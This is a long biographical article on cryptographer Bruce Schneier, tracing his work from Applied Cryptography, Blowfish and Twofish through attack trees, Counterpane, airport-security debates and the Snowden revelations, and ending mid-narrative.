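# Bruce Schneier: career from cryptography to writing on AI and democracy

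## Early career, Applied Cryptography and the ciphers

Bruce Schneier (born 1963) is an American cryptographer and security writer. He became known in the mid-1990s for *Applied Cryptography*, a reference book on encryption for programmers, and now writes mostly about AI, trust and democracy. Most of his work is about what keeps people secure, and his answer has changed over time. In the 1990s his answer was mathematics, and around 2000 it became a managed process in which people watch a system and respond when something fails. In the 2010s he looked to law and to limits on what governments and companies may do, and more recently to AI that people can trust and that is accountable to the public.

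### Keys, blocks and open review

Encryption turns a readable message into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. The key is a string of bits, and there are 2^n possible keys of n bits. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one, which is called brute force. Each extra bit doubles the work. In the early 1990s the usual choice was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government standard from 1977 with a 56-bit key. Its 72 quadrillion or so possible keys were no longer enough. In *The Blowfish Encryption Algorithm*, Schneier (1995) cited a design for a million-dollar machine that could find a DES key in three and a half hours.

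DES is a block cipher, which means it cuts the data into blocks of a fixed size (64 bits, in this case) and scrambles each block under the key. It does this by repeating a fairly simple step, called a round, sixteen times. A single round is easy to attack, and the repetition is meant to make the whole cipher hard to attack. But nobody knows how to prove that a practical block cipher has no shortcut, meaning an attack that takes less work than brute force.

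Without a proof that a cipher is secure, cryptographers rely on open review. The designer publishes everything except the key, and outsiders try to break the design before anyone relies on it. In *Preface to the Second Edition*, Schneier (1996) used a safe to explain the idea. Locking a letter in a safe and hiding the safe in New York provides only obscurity. The letter is secure if the world's best safecrackers still cannot read it after being given the safe, its blueprints and a hundred identical safes with their combinations.

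Schneier wrote in 1998 that anyone, from beginner to expert, can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves, but that it is hard to design one that nobody else can break after years of trying. On this view, a designer's own confidence is weak evidence that a cipher is secure. The writer Cory Doctorow later named a version of this idea "Schneier's law", although Edgar Allan Poe had made much the same point in 1841.

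### The book

After earning a physics degree from the University of Rochester in 1984, Schneier found that engineering firms wanted an engineering degree and physics employers wanted a master's, as he told Amorosi in *BT's Bruce Schneier*. Through a Navy recruiter, he got a job working on cryptography for the government. The job was at a naval station in Washington, across the street from American University, so he took a master's in computer science at the university in 1988, according to the alumni profile *Security Guru Bruce Schneier '88 Demystifies Technology*. AT&T Bell Labs hired him in 1990 and laid him off in 1991.

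He then began writing about cryptography for computer magazines, including the programmers' monthly *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. The book he wanted to read on the subject did not exist, so he turned his articles into a proposal, which the publisher John Wiley bought. In the finished book, he thanks Bell Labs "for firing me and making this all possible".

Whitfield Diffie, who had proposed public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman in 1975, explained why the book had a market. In the 1970s so little had been published openly that a newcomer could hardly learn the field, but twenty years later there were thousands of papers. A researcher could cope with that, but Diffie (1996), in *Foreword*, pointed out that an engineer who merely wanted to use cryptography had to spend long hours finding and studying research before designing anything. Schneier gathered the research into one volume and left out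 most of the theory.

Schneier wrote the first edition of *Applied Cryptography* in 1993, and it carries a 1994 copyright. The much larger second edition is dated 1996, but *How to Scramble Your Mail* (Tanaka and Stone, 1995) reviewed it in *Newsweek* in early December 1995. It begins with protocols, the step-by-step exchanges that let people do things with cryptography, from sending a secret message to flipping a coin over the telephone. To flip the coin, one person picks a number and sends a scrambled version that cannot be changed afterwards, the other guesses odd or even, and the first then reveals the number so that both can check. The book then covers keys, catalogues many algorithms, discusses real products and politics, and prints source code.

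The second edition also printed RC4, a cipher that RSA Data Security had kept as a trade secret. In *Entries Tagged "Applied Cryptography"*, Schneier (2025) recalls that RC4 was secret until the book came out. But he wrote in a September 1995 magazine article that it was already circulating on the Internet, so the book was probably its first appearance in print rather than the original leak.

The catalogue had a political argument behind it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had spent billions of dollars on cryptography, as had its foreign counterparts, and private individuals had nothing comparable. Schneier argued that by the 1990s academic research had closed enough of the gap that an ordinary person with a good published cipher could keep a secret from a major government. Such a cipher protects a dissident as well as it protects an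 army, and anyone can use it without permission.

In the preface to *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier was responding to the Clipper chip, a government-backed device that would encrypt phone calls while letting the authorities listen. Its defenders said the law would limit the listening. Schneier replied that law enforcement had illegally tapped Martin Luther King's phones and could tap a Clipper phone just as easily. Legal safeguards work only as long as officials obey them, so he concluded that "we need to protect ourselves with mathematics."

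Mathematics protects people only if somebody builds the system around it correctly. In the same preface, Schneier writes that managing keys is harder than anything else in cryptography, and that otherwise sound systems often fail on it. The book was not an entirely safe guide to building such systems. An anonymous reviewer in a 1994 newsletter for NSA staff called it a "600-page jumble" that "can't be trusted for accuracy". The reviewer noted fifteen pages of published corrections and found that Schneier had named the wrong number in describing an attack on RSA, a widely used public-key cipher. When the agency released the newsletters, Schneier reprinted the review and conceded that some of the math had been sloppy. By 2009 he agreed with the security engineer John Viega that nobody should design a system from the book. In the anniversary edition's *Introduction*, he later described its mood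 as an "unshakable belief that technology trumped politics".

### The disk that was a munition

Phil Karn, a network engineer at Qualcomm acting on his own behalf, used the book to test US export law. Encryption software was then on the Munitions List, so exporting it required a license. An exporter unsure whether an item was covered could ask the State Department for a ruling. In February 1994, Karn (1994) asked about the book itself in *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for "Applied Cryptography"*, noting that it contained complete C code for fourteen entries, ranging from obsolete ciphers such as the German Enigma to strong modern ones such as IDEA. On March 2 the department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction.

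A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk that held only the code printed in the book. This time the department said no, ruling that the disk was a defense article. Robinson (1994), the director of its Office of Defense Trade Controls, wrote that the files were "not an exact representation" of the book, because each listing now had its own file that a programmer could easily compile. Robinson described this as "an added value" to anyone who wanted to put encryption into a product.

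Karn (1994), in *Appeal of Commodity Classification*, replied that the book's layout already showed where each routine began and ended, under the same names as the files on the disk, so the only real difference was the medium. Anyone abroad could scan or type in the pages, and once one person had done so, the files could be sent everywhere by modem. Karn added that the First Amendment protects publication on a disk as much as on paper.

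The department rejected two appeals, and Karn sued in September 1995. In March 1996 the district court ruled for the government. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List. The judge assumed for argument's sake that source code is speech, but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. He also found that it was not irrational to treat the book and disk differently, since Karn had conceded that working from the printed page took more time and effort.

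That concession is the best point in the government's favor, but it is a small one, since only one person has to do the extra typing, and only once. Oddly, the department released the information and stopped the object that most resembled a product. This is nearly the same distinction Schneier made in the second preface, where he wrote that "cryptography products may be declared illegal, but the information will never be".

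Karn never got a ruling that settled the matter. While an appeal was pending, the government moved encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back. New regulations that took effect on January 14, 2000 effectively lifted export restrictions on publicly available source code, so Karn let the court dismiss the suit as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote that this was less satisfying than winning but gave him, for practical purposes, everything he wanted. The disk became exportable through a change in regulations, which fits awkwardly with the book's ranking of mathematics above law.

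### Blowfish

Schneier also designed ciphers. In December 1993 he presented Blowfish at a workshop in Cambridge, England, as a possible replacement for DES. Most alternatives were unusable. Companies held patents on some, and the government kept the Clipper chip's algorithm secret. In *Description of a New Variable-Length Key, 64-Bit Block Cipher (Blowfish)*, Schneier (1994) put the cipher in the public domain and invited everyone to attack it. *Dr. Dobb's Journal* offered $1,000 for the best attack.

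Blowfish works on blocks of 64 bits and takes a key of up to 448 bits. It relies heavily on XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ; doing it twice with the same string restores the original. From the key, Blowfish first prepares eighteen 32-bit subkeys, P1 to P18, and four tables of 256 entries each, which cryptographers call S-boxes. Encryption then goes as follows:

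1. Split the block into a left and a right half of 32 bits.
2. XOR the left half with the subkey for this round.
3. Feed the left half into a function F, and XOR the output into the right half.
4. Swap the halves and start the next round.

After sixteen rounds the cipher undoes the last swap and XORs the two remaining subkeys into the halves. F cuts its 32-bit input into four bytes a, b, c and d, looks each one up in its own table, and combines the results, with addition modulo 2^32:

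F = ((S1[a] + S2[b]) XOR S3[c]) + S4[d]

Each round XORs the right half with a value that depends only on the left half, so a recipient with the key can recompute that value and XOR it out without inverting F. Decryption is the same procedure with the subkeys in reverse order.

Blowfish's tables are unusual because they depend on the key, so an attacker does not know their contents and cannot study them in advance, as they could with the fixed, public tables in DES. To build them, the cipher fills the subkeys and tables with the digits of pi (Schneier wanted random-looking numbers unrelated to the algorithm) and XORs the user's key into the subkeys, repeating the key as needed. Then it encrypts a block of zeros and writes the result over the first two subkeys, P1 and P2. It encrypts that result to replace P3 and P4, and continues until it has replaced all the subkeys and table entries.

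Blowfish's key setup fills eighteen 4-byte subkeys and four tables of 256 four-byte entries, a total of 4,168 bytes. Each encryption produces 8 bytes, so setup takes 521 encryptions before Blowfish can encrypt any data. An attacker has to repeat the setup for every key tested and then run one trial encryption. That makes 522 encryptions per key, or roughly 2^9, which slows the search about as much as adding nine bits to the key. Setup also slows legitimate users each time they change keys, and Schneier said Blowfish suited only uses where the key seldom changes, such as a file encryptor.

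The block size is a more serious limit, and a longer key cannot fix it. There are 2^64 possible ciphertext blocks. Among N blocks there are about N²/2 pairs, and any given pair matches with probability 1/2^64, so when N = 2^32 the expected number of matches is one half. At 8 bytes each, 2^32 blocks total 32 GiB, which a fast connection can carry in under an hour.

A match matters because programs often use block ciphers in cipher block chaining, which XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. If two ciphertext blocks match, their inputs to the cipher were equal, so an eavesdropper can XOR the two preceding ciphertext blocks to get the XOR of the two message blocks. An eavesdropper who knows one message block can then work out the other.

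For years practitioners treated this as a theoretical problem. *Sweet32* (2016) demonstrated the attack against OpenVPN, a popular program for private network connections that used Blowfish by default. The attacker was assumed to be able to watch the encrypted traffic and run a script in the victim's browser that sent the same login secret thousands of times a second. The first match came after 30 minutes, and the attack recovered the 16-byte secret after 18.6 hours and 705 GB of traffic. It relied on Blowfish's 64-bit blocks, not a break of the cipher itself, and also worked on Triple-DES, which has the same block size. *Sweet32* recommended switching to a cipher with 128-bit blocks, for which the corresponding limit is 2^64 blocks of 16 bytes, or 256 EiB. By 2007 Schneier was already recommending Twofish, his own cipher with 128-bit blocks, to people who asked about Blowfish.

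### Twofish and the AES contest

Twofish grew out of a public competition. On January 2, 1997, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it would develop an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to protect sensitive but unclassified government data "well into the next century", in the words of NIST's *The Advanced Encryption Standard* (1999). NIST called for candidates that September, requiring them to support 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

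Schneier entered with a team that included John Kelsey, David Wagner and Niels Ferguson. Twofish keeps the sixteen rounds and the key-dependent tables of Blowfish, but it builds the tables from small fixed pieces, so a device short of memory can compute entries as it needs them. That removes the compulsory 521 encryptions. By January 1999, according to the log *Twofish and AES News*, the team had it running at 258 clock cycles per block on a Pentium Pro, about 16 cycles per byte. Their book on the cipher appeared the same year. (Some bibliographies list it under 1996, before there was a contest to enter.)

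Fifteen teams submitted ciphers to the AES contest in 1998 and then analyzed one another's work, an open review on a scale no lone designer could have arranged. The Twofish team published analyses of FROG in August and Magenta in September, and offered $10,000 in prizes for attacks on Twofish. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: Twofish, MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Data Security, Serpent from Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen, and Rijndael from the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues submitted their last arguments about the selection in May 2000, in *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*.

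Rijndael won on October 2, 2000. In a briefing that month, NIST judged all five finalists secure enough and knew of no attacks on any of them. It chose Rijndael for its combination of security, performance, efficiency, ease of implementation and flexibility. Rijndael ran consistently well in hardware and software on many kinds of machine, which matters more than being the best at any one thing for a standard that has to work on everything from smart cards to servers. Schneier took the loss well, telling a reporter that NIST "did a phenomenal job" in a story that HPCwire (2000) carried.

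Both of Schneier's ciphers have held up against attacks on their design. The 1994 prize contest drew five entries on Blowfish. Kelsey broke a three-round version but could not extend the attack to more rounds. Serge Vaudenay studied a simplified Blowfish in which the attacker knows the tables, and found an attack that needs 2^(8r+1) chosen messages for r rounds. At eight rounds that is 2^65, more than the number of possible 64-bit blocks, so the attack cannot work. Vaudenay also found that about one key in 2^14 is weak, and for these keys the attack needs only 2^(4r+1) messages. At the full sixteen rounds that is also 2^65, so the attack fails there too.

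Schneier reported all this in 1995 and still asked for more analysis before anyone called Blowfish secure. Since then, no one has published a practical attack on the full sixteen rounds of Blowfish or Twofish. As Schneier put it, confidence in a cipher grows as group after group tries to break it and fails. After 2000, those groups had far more reason to try AES than Twofish, so the lack of a practical attack is somewhat weaker evidence of Twofish's security than it sounds.

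Schneier later worked with Ferguson and others on Yarrow (1999) and Fortuna (2003), which generate the unpredictable numbers used to make keys. He also helped design Skein, a hash function, which condenses any file into a short fingerprint. Skein was one of five finalists in NIST's next big contest, for a new hash standard, but lost in 2012.

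## Security as a process: the companies, the newsletter and the years after 9/11

In 2000 Schneier published *Secrets and Lies*, a book on computer security for general readers. He explains in the preface that he wrote it "partly to correct a mistake". The mistake was *Applied Cryptography*, in which he had promised ciphers that would keep secrets for millennia and told readers to protect themselves with mathematics. "It's just not true," he now wrote. *The Economist*'s reviewer, in *Put Not Your Trust in Maths*, thought such a reversal by an acknowledged expert was reason enough to take notice.

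Schneier had spent the intervening years as a security consultant, and was surprised to find that his clients' systems failed for reasons outside the mathematics. The ciphers were no weaker than before, but there were flaws in the machines and programs that ran them, in the networks that connected those machines, and in the way people used them. A strong cipher does little for someone whose password is easy to guess, or whose computer lets an intruder read messages before they are encrypted. Schneier concluded that some flaws will always remain, because modern systems have so many parts, some of them unknown even to the designers.

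If so, prevention will sometimes fail, and encryption offers only prevention. Udell (2000) reports in *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies* that Schneier abandoned the book for a while because he had no hope to offer in it. He found some by looking at the physical world, where door locks and banks are insecure too and civilization carries on. A safe that takes thirty minutes to crack is much more useful if an alarm brings a guard in ten. Schneier summed up his view as "Security is a process, not a product," and wanted computer security to also rely on people who detect an attack, respond to it and hunt down whoever was responsible.

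Udell admired the book but thought it went too far in criticizing digital certificates, the electronic credentials used to verify the identity of a website or a sender. Schneier called them "a complete sham" for online shopping, because his real protection was the credit card rule that capped his loss from a stolen card at $50. Udell signed all his e-mail with a certificate and replied that this gave recipients far more assurance than an unsigned message. Udell seems right, because the $50 rule protects a shopper's money but not a private letter or a medical record.

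### The cheapest way in

Schneier used attack trees to find the weak points in a system. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a diagram and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Some branches are alternatives (OR), and others are steps the attacker must complete together (AND). The analyst assigns a cost to each of the lowest branches and works upward. The cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest child, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs.

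Suppose a rival company wants to read an executive's encrypted e-mail, and has four ways to do it. The costs are invented:

- Break the cipher: $1 trillion
- Bribe the assistant who prints the messages: $10,000
- Steal the key: $4,500
  - steal the laptop that holds it ($3,000), AND
  - learn the passphrase, with a hidden camera ($1,500) OR by guessing ($4,000)
- Infect the laptop: $2,500
  - buy a malicious program ($2,000), AND
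  - trick the executive into opening it ($500)

The cheapest attack, infecting the laptop, costs $2,500. A longer key would greatly increase the trillion-dollar cost of breaking the encryption but wouldn't change the cost of infecting the laptop. If the company buys protection that raises that cost to $20,000, the rival can still steal the key for only $4,500. Schneier found the same pattern when he drew a tree for PGP, a popular e-mail encryption program. The choice between a 1,024-bit and a 2,048-bit key, which worried users, hardly mattered because recording their keystrokes was much easier than breaking either key.

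The cost at the root of the tree depends on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that such estimates assume an attacker who hires other people, whereas a skilled intruder may mostly need time. The analyst may also have missed an alternative attack. Adding one can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it, so a tree with accurate costs but missing alternatives can make the system look safer than it is. Schneier advised passing the tree around, possibly for months, and admitted there was always a chance of forgetting an attack. This is another reason to have people watching the system, since they may notice an attack that nobody put in the tree.

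Schneier applied for a patent on attack trees in December 1996, but he was not their only inventor. Amenaza Technologies' *Attack Tree Origins* infers from a paper he wrote with US government researchers that the intelligence community had been working on attack trees for some time. It credits Schneier with making them widely known through his talks in the late 1990s.

### Did the first book mislead engineers?

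A colleague once told Schneier that the world was full of bad security systems designed by people who had read *Applied Cryptography*. Schneier came to think that readers treated cryptography as "magic security dust" to sprinkle over their software. In 2003 he and Niels Ferguson, who had worked with him on Twofish, published *Practical Cryptography* to supply what the first book had left out. They recommend one option instead of dozens of algorithms and explain how to implement it correctly. *Practical Cryptography* covers a single problem, how two people can communicate securely, starting with the choice of cipher and continuing to everything that has to surround it. In the preface they claim that cryptography had done more in the past decade to damage the security of digital systems than to improve it.

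There is little evidence for such a strong claim. The colleague's remark is an anecdote, and it doesn't show what those engineers would have built without the book. Some of them would probably have invented their own ciphers, which would have been worse. Schneier was also too hard on himself when he wrote that he "didn't talk at all about the context", since he had warned in his 1996 preface that managing keys was the hardest part. But a warning in a preface is easy to forget after hundreds of pages of algorithms and source code. *Applied Cryptography* gave engineers all the parts but little help in putting them together, so it probably did mislead some of them, even where it was correct.

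### Counterpane, BT, Resilient and IBM

Schneier also turned the idea into a business, co-founding Counterpane Internet Security in 1999 and becoming its chief technology officer. Most security companies sold software for customers to install, but Counterpane sold the services of trained staff who tried to detect and stop attacks before they did serious damage, according to *BT Buys Counterpane to Shore Up Customer Data*.

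In the first quarter of 2002, Counterpane monitored 30 billion events on its customers' networks, researched 57,000 potential intrusions and found 10,000 real ones, according to company figures that Schneier (2002) reported in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. About one event in 500,000 needed a closer look, and roughly one in six of those was an intrusion. No staff could read 30 billion events, so machines had to do most of the sorting, but people still had to separate the 10,000 intrusions from the 47,000 false alarms.

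Counterpane also advertised that only 0.006% of attacks succeeded while it was watching, and that none lasted long enough to cause damage. The percentage is hard to interpret. It cannot be a share of the 10,000 intrusions, because 0.006% of 10,000 is less than one. The company also could not count intrusions that its analysts never noticed.

In the same issue, Schneier argued that companies would not pay for good security until the law made them liable for bad security. Once it did, they would buy insurance, and the insurers would push them toward standard, outsourced security services. Schneier had a financial interest in this prediction about insurers because his company, Counterpane, sold such a service. That is a reason to be wary of the prediction, but the case for liability does not depend on it.

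The British telecommunications company BT announced on October 25, 2006 that it had bought Counterpane, which by then monitored 550 networks. BT (2006) gave no price, but put Counterpane's gross assets at $6.8 million at the end of 2004. *Counterpane is snapped up* (Furber, 2006) cited press reports of more than $20 million, while Silicon Valley Watcher's *BT buys Schneier's Counterpane* mentioned speculation of up to $40 million. The two estimates may be the same figure in different currencies. Blue Boar (2006) cited a report of £21 million, or about $40 million, in the security mailing list post *lots of monkeys staring at a screen....security?*, and added that Counterpane had raised quite a bit more than that in venture capital.

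If that is right, the investors lost money even though there was demand for network monitoring. IBM was about to pay $1.3 billion for another monitoring company, Internet Security Systems, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *BT Buys Security Specialist Counterpane* (2006).

Schneier stayed on, and by 2008 his title was chief security technology officer of BT. When blog readers worried about his independence, Schneier (2006) told them BT was not "looking for me to become a corporate shill". He left at the end of 2013, the year he began working with the Snowden documents, and became CTO of Co3 Systems, later renamed Resilient Systems. Counterpane had mostly sold detection, while Co3 sold software for responding to breaches. The software helped a company track who had to do what, including which authorities and customers the law required it to notify.

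IBM bought Resilient in the spring of 2016. *Don't Tell Alice and Bob* (2019), a story in *The Register*, gave a rumored price of $100 million. Schneier announced in *I'm Leaving IBM* (2019) that his last day at the company was June 28, 2019.

Schneier was never CTO of IBM, although speaker agencies sometimes say he was. Infoshare's conference profile, *Bruce Schneier*, lists him as CTO of "Resilient, an IBM Company", which is easy to misread as IBM itself. His title at IBM was "Special Advisor", which he called "nicely ambiguous".

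### Crypto-Gram and the blog

Schneier kept publishing on his own through all these jobs. He started *Crypto-Gram*, a free monthly e-mail newsletter, in 1998, and the blog *Schneier on Security* in 2004. He first used the blog to post essays before they went into the newsletter, so that readers could comment while the news was fresh. Over time the newsletter became a monthly edition of the blog. By January 2006, he was telling subscribers at the top of the issue that the same essays appeared on the blog (Schneier, 2006).

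In *50- and 100-Word Biographies*, Schneier puts the combined readership of the two publications at more than 250,000 people. Because the figure is his own and covers both, it is best taken as a rough indication of size. The newsletter also promoted his company, Counterpane. The April 2002 issue had a section of company news, with customer stories and the cities where Schneier would be presenting its service.

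### The five-step test

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Schneier began applying the same ideas to terrorism. The blogger libertango quotes a 2002 profile in *The Atlantic* in which Schneier compared the rush for high-tech security to his own early faith in cryptography. In his view, advocates of the new technology should have asked how well it failed instead of how well it worked.

In the same April 2002 newsletter, Schneier offered readers a "foolproof, five-step" way to judge any security measure. A revised version runs through *Beyond Fear* (2003), whose first chapter, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, sets out the questions:

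1. What assets are you trying to protect?
2. What are the risks to them?
3. How well does the measure reduce those risks?
4. What other risks does it cause?
5. What costs and trade-offs does it impose?

The final decision is whether the benefit in step 3 is worth the risks and costs in steps 4 and 5. The rule on liquids at American airports is a good test case because Schneier argued about it directly with Kip Hawley, who ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens passengers, from 2005 to 2009. In 2007 the rule allowed containers of up to three ounces, all of which had to fit in a one-quart plastic bag.

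The asset is an airliner and everyone on it. Protecting the whole country from terrorism would be a different problem with a different answer. The risk is a liquid bomb like the ones that plotters arrested in Britain in August 2006 had planned to use.

Schneier's main objection to the third step was that passengers faced no penalty for trying to bring a large bottle through. Screeners do not need to catch every gun to deter people from bringing one, because a passenger caught with a gun is arrested. Schneier (2007) pointed out in *Interview with Kip Hawley* that a passenger caught with a large bottle loses it but still boards, and can try again another day. If screeners catch 90% of bottles, someone who tries seven times has a slightly better than even chance of getting one through (1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52). Passengers could also bring a large bottle openly by labeling it as saline solution.

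Hawley provides the best evidence for the fourth step. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay reposted in *Former TSA chief op-ed is surprisingly honest* (Forno, 2012), he described a test in which the TSA put dummy bomb parts near cigarette lighters, which were banned at the time. Screeners found the lighters and missed the bomb parts. A long list of banned objects can distract screeners from the few that matter, and adding liquids made the list longer.

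The costs in step 5 are harder to attribute to one rule. Schneier (2012), in *Economist Debates*, put the extra waiting time from TSA procedures at 19.5 minutes per passenger in 2004, worth $10 billion a year, and added that about 500 more people a year died on the roads because they drove instead of flying. These figures cover airport security as a whole, and the 2004 estimate predates the liquids rule.

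Schneier concluded that the rule was not worth it. Someone who thought liquid bombs were more likely, or harder to build from small bottles, could go through the same five steps and decide to keep the rule. As Schneier says in the book, the steps are only a way to evaluate a proposed answer and do not produce one.

### Security theater and movie plots

Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003 for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. His example in Mother Jones (2009) is the guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby, although nobody has explained how having a photo ID makes a visitor safe. He thought politicians produced security theater because frightened people want to see something done.

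Schneier never thought the feeling of security was worthless. In *Beyond Fear* he wrote that living in constant fear would take away much of what people want security for, but that the feeling should rest on something real. By 2008 he had changed his view and accepted that some security theater has its uses, as Glaskowsky (2008) reported in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*.

A related mistake is to prepare for what Schneier called movie-plot threats, terrorist attacks imagined in vivid detail. From 2006 to 2015 he ran a contest on his blog for the best one. Schneier (2007), in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, told entrants that the contest was a joke with a serious point. He argued that a defense is not much use if it works only when defenders guess what terrorists will do next, because there are hundreds of possible tactics and millions of targets. He preferred to spend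 the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, though, Schneier defended checks on test results that he could easily have faked. This broadly fits what he had told Hawley in 2007, that airport screening was not like removing contaminants from food, where removing 90% makes the food 90% safer. A single bomb that gets through can destroy a plane. An epidemic is more like the food, because a check that keeps most infected people off planes slows the spread even if a few cheat.

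### Hawley's defense

Hawley rejected the idea that the TSA was only guessing at plots. The agency had tested liquid explosives with the national laboratories and found that a small enough container was no serious threat, whatever was in it, so he replaced a total ban with a size limit. He said the research also showed that combining several small bottles into a bomb after the checkpoint was not viable, though he could not give details. An attacker who tried this also risked being caught, because an officer suspicious of a bottle or its owner could question the passenger and search the bags.

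Schneier accused the TSA of "cover your ass" security, meaning that it screened shoes only because Richard Reid had tried to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb in 2001. Hawley answered that the TSA had received intelligence for years about improved shoe bombs, including ones with no metal, and that it would be stupid not to address a method terrorists were still working on.

Hawley also thought critics paid too much attention to the checkpoint. The TSA assumed that terrorists would adapt, so it added layers that did not depend on guessing the weapon, such as intelligence, dogs, air marshals and officers trained to watch behavior. He told Schneier that the behavior teams had picked out more people of interest to counterterrorism than all the searches for prohibited items. Schneier called this the most promising new measure the TSA had. Hawley said reports that testers could sneak 90% of weapons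 past screeners were wrong or badly misleading, because testers used inside knowledge to attack one weakness repeatedly until the TSA fixed it.

Much of this rests on evidence that Hawley could not publish, so outsiders mostly have to decide whether to trust him. Schneier had spent his career telling people not to trust a cipher on its designer's word, and he was unlikely to accept the TSA's claims on that basis.

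But Schneier's own account of a failed bombing in 2009 gives a good argument for screening. A man tried to blow up a flight with explosives in his underwear. Because airports screened for ordinary bombs, Schneier wrote, the man had to build an unreliable one, which took twenty minutes in the lavatory and did not explode. So screening can save a plane without catching anyone. Schneier credited the screening that existed before 2001, but the rules on shoes and liquids could work the same way, by ruling out the easier designs. That weakens his complaint that the TSA had never caught a terrorist. It does not show that the later rules were worth their cost, and Schneier said the TSA had never done the cost-benefit analysis that might show this.

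### The Economist debate

*The Economist* had the two men debate airport security online from March 20 to 30, 2012. The motion was that changes since 9/11 had done more harm than good. Schneier argued that only reinforcing the cockpit doors and convincing passengers to fight back had made flying safer. He wanted to add screening of checked bags and airport workers but otherwise return to the checkpoints of 2001.

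Hawley opened by citing more than six billion safe passenger arrivals since the attacks as proof that the measures had succeeded. Schneier replied that the six billion arrivals before 9/11 had been just as safe, and that attacks were too rare for such a count to prove much.

Readers voted 87% to 13% for Schneier. Barnes, who moderated the debate, had expected Hawley to have the harder job but was still surprised by how strongly people felt (Barnes, 2012, *Airport security*). Voters chose to take part, and some probably already agreed with Schneier, because he told his blog readers about the debate while it was running and asked them what he should say next (Schneier, 2012, *The Economist Debate on Airplane Security*). Voting was open from the first day, so the result does not show how many minds he changed.

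Voters who flew knew what the lines and pat-downs were like. *Schneier-v-Hawley on TSA (Economist debate)* (Forno, 2012) reposts a comment whose writer would "much rather have less hassle and higher risk". That preference is legitimate, but people cannot learn from flying often how many attacks the screening prevented. The vote is therefore good evidence that these readers were fed up with airport security, but poor evidence about whether it worked.

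Hawley's *Wall Street Journal* essay, published two weeks later, is more informative. "Airport security in America is broken," he began. He wanted to allow all liquids, remove most items from the banned list, give officers more discretion and make searches less predictable. Schneier reported in *Hawley Channels His Inner Schneier* that people were asking whether he had ghostwritten the essay.

The two still disagreed about what the TSA was for. Hawley maintained that each measure had a reason and provided some security. He thought the TSA could allow liquids again because scanners could now check them, and he wanted to make better use of its officers. Schneier wanted to cut most of the agency's work and spend the money on finding plotters before they reached the airport.

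## Surveillance and regulation: Harvard, the advocacy boards and Inrupt

In the 2010s Schneier's old argument for legal liability became central to his work. His earlier advice mostly assumed that the people running a system wanted to secure it and needed to learn how. But many of the people who could fix an insecure system have little reason to. A camera maker loses nothing when hackers use its cameras to attack somebody else's website, and advertising companies and spy agencies both benefit when personal data is easy to get. Better ciphers do not change those incentives, so Schneier turned to law and to limits on power.

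### Liars and Outliers

*Liars and Outliers* (2012) begins with trust. People rely on strangers all day, although almost any stranger could gain by cheating. Schneier names four pressures that keep most of them honest: morals, reputation, institutions that make and enforce rules, and security systems. In a shop, most customers refrain from stealing because they think it is wrong, and some worry about what the neighbors would say. Others fear prosecution, and locks and cameras stop some of the rest.

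Morals and reputation work best in small groups where people know one another, so a large society must rely more on laws and technology. Laws matter most for large corporations, which have no conscience and can repair a bad reputation with advertising. New technology can give cheats an advantage, because they often adopt it before lawmakers respond.

Schneier did not want to eliminate all cheating, because that would take a very intrusive state and because some rule-breakers are right, such as the Americans who helped slaves escape. The theory explains why a society needs several kinds of pressure, but it gives no way to work out how much of each. It therefore could not settle how much surveillance is too much, a question people were widely debating a year later.

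### The Snowden documents

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. Schneier worked on them with the *Guardian* journalist Glenn Greenwald. He wrote in *How to Remain Secure Against the NSA* (2013) that by September 5 he had spent two weeks with the newspaper and read hundreds of top-secret documents.

That day *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and ProPublica jointly reported that the NSA could get around much of the encryption on the Internet. Schneier had no part in the story, which was under way before he arrived, but he wrote two essays to go with it. On his blog, Schneier (2013) explained in *The NSA Is Breaking Most Encryption on the Internet* that the agency did this mainly by cheating, not by mathematics. It had deliberately weakened security standards and products.

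One suspect standard was Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST had adopted in 2006 to generate the unpredictable numbers that programs use to make keys. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who had worked with Schneier on Twofish, showed that whoever chose the generator's two public constants could have kept a secret relation between them. Anyone who knew the relation could predict the rest of the generator's output from about 32 bytes, and so recover keys without breaking any cipher. Schneier warned his readers that year. Open review had found the problem, but nobody had the power or the motive to remove the generator from products, and NIST advised against it only after the 2013 reports linked it to the NSA.

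Schneier's advice to *Guardian* readers followed from how the NSA works. The agency eavesdrops mainly in the network, where one tap covers many people, while breaking into a single computer takes effort and risks discovery. He gave them five suggestions:

1. Hide in the network by using Tor, a service that relays traffic through several computers to conceal who is talking to whom.
2. Encrypt communications.
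3. Keep really important files on a computer that has never been online.
4. Be suspicious of commercial encryption, especially from large vendors.
5. Prefer public encryption that has to work with other people's versions, because a secret change is harder to hide there.

"Trust the math," he told them, advice he might also have given in 1996. But in his blog post he added, "The math is good, but math has no agency." Programmers have to turn the math into code, and the NSA had subverted the code. He also admitted that typical users could not follow most of his advice. In the other essay, reprinted in his newsletter, Schneier (2013) called on engineers to repair the Internet and wanted technologists to help governments make technology policy.

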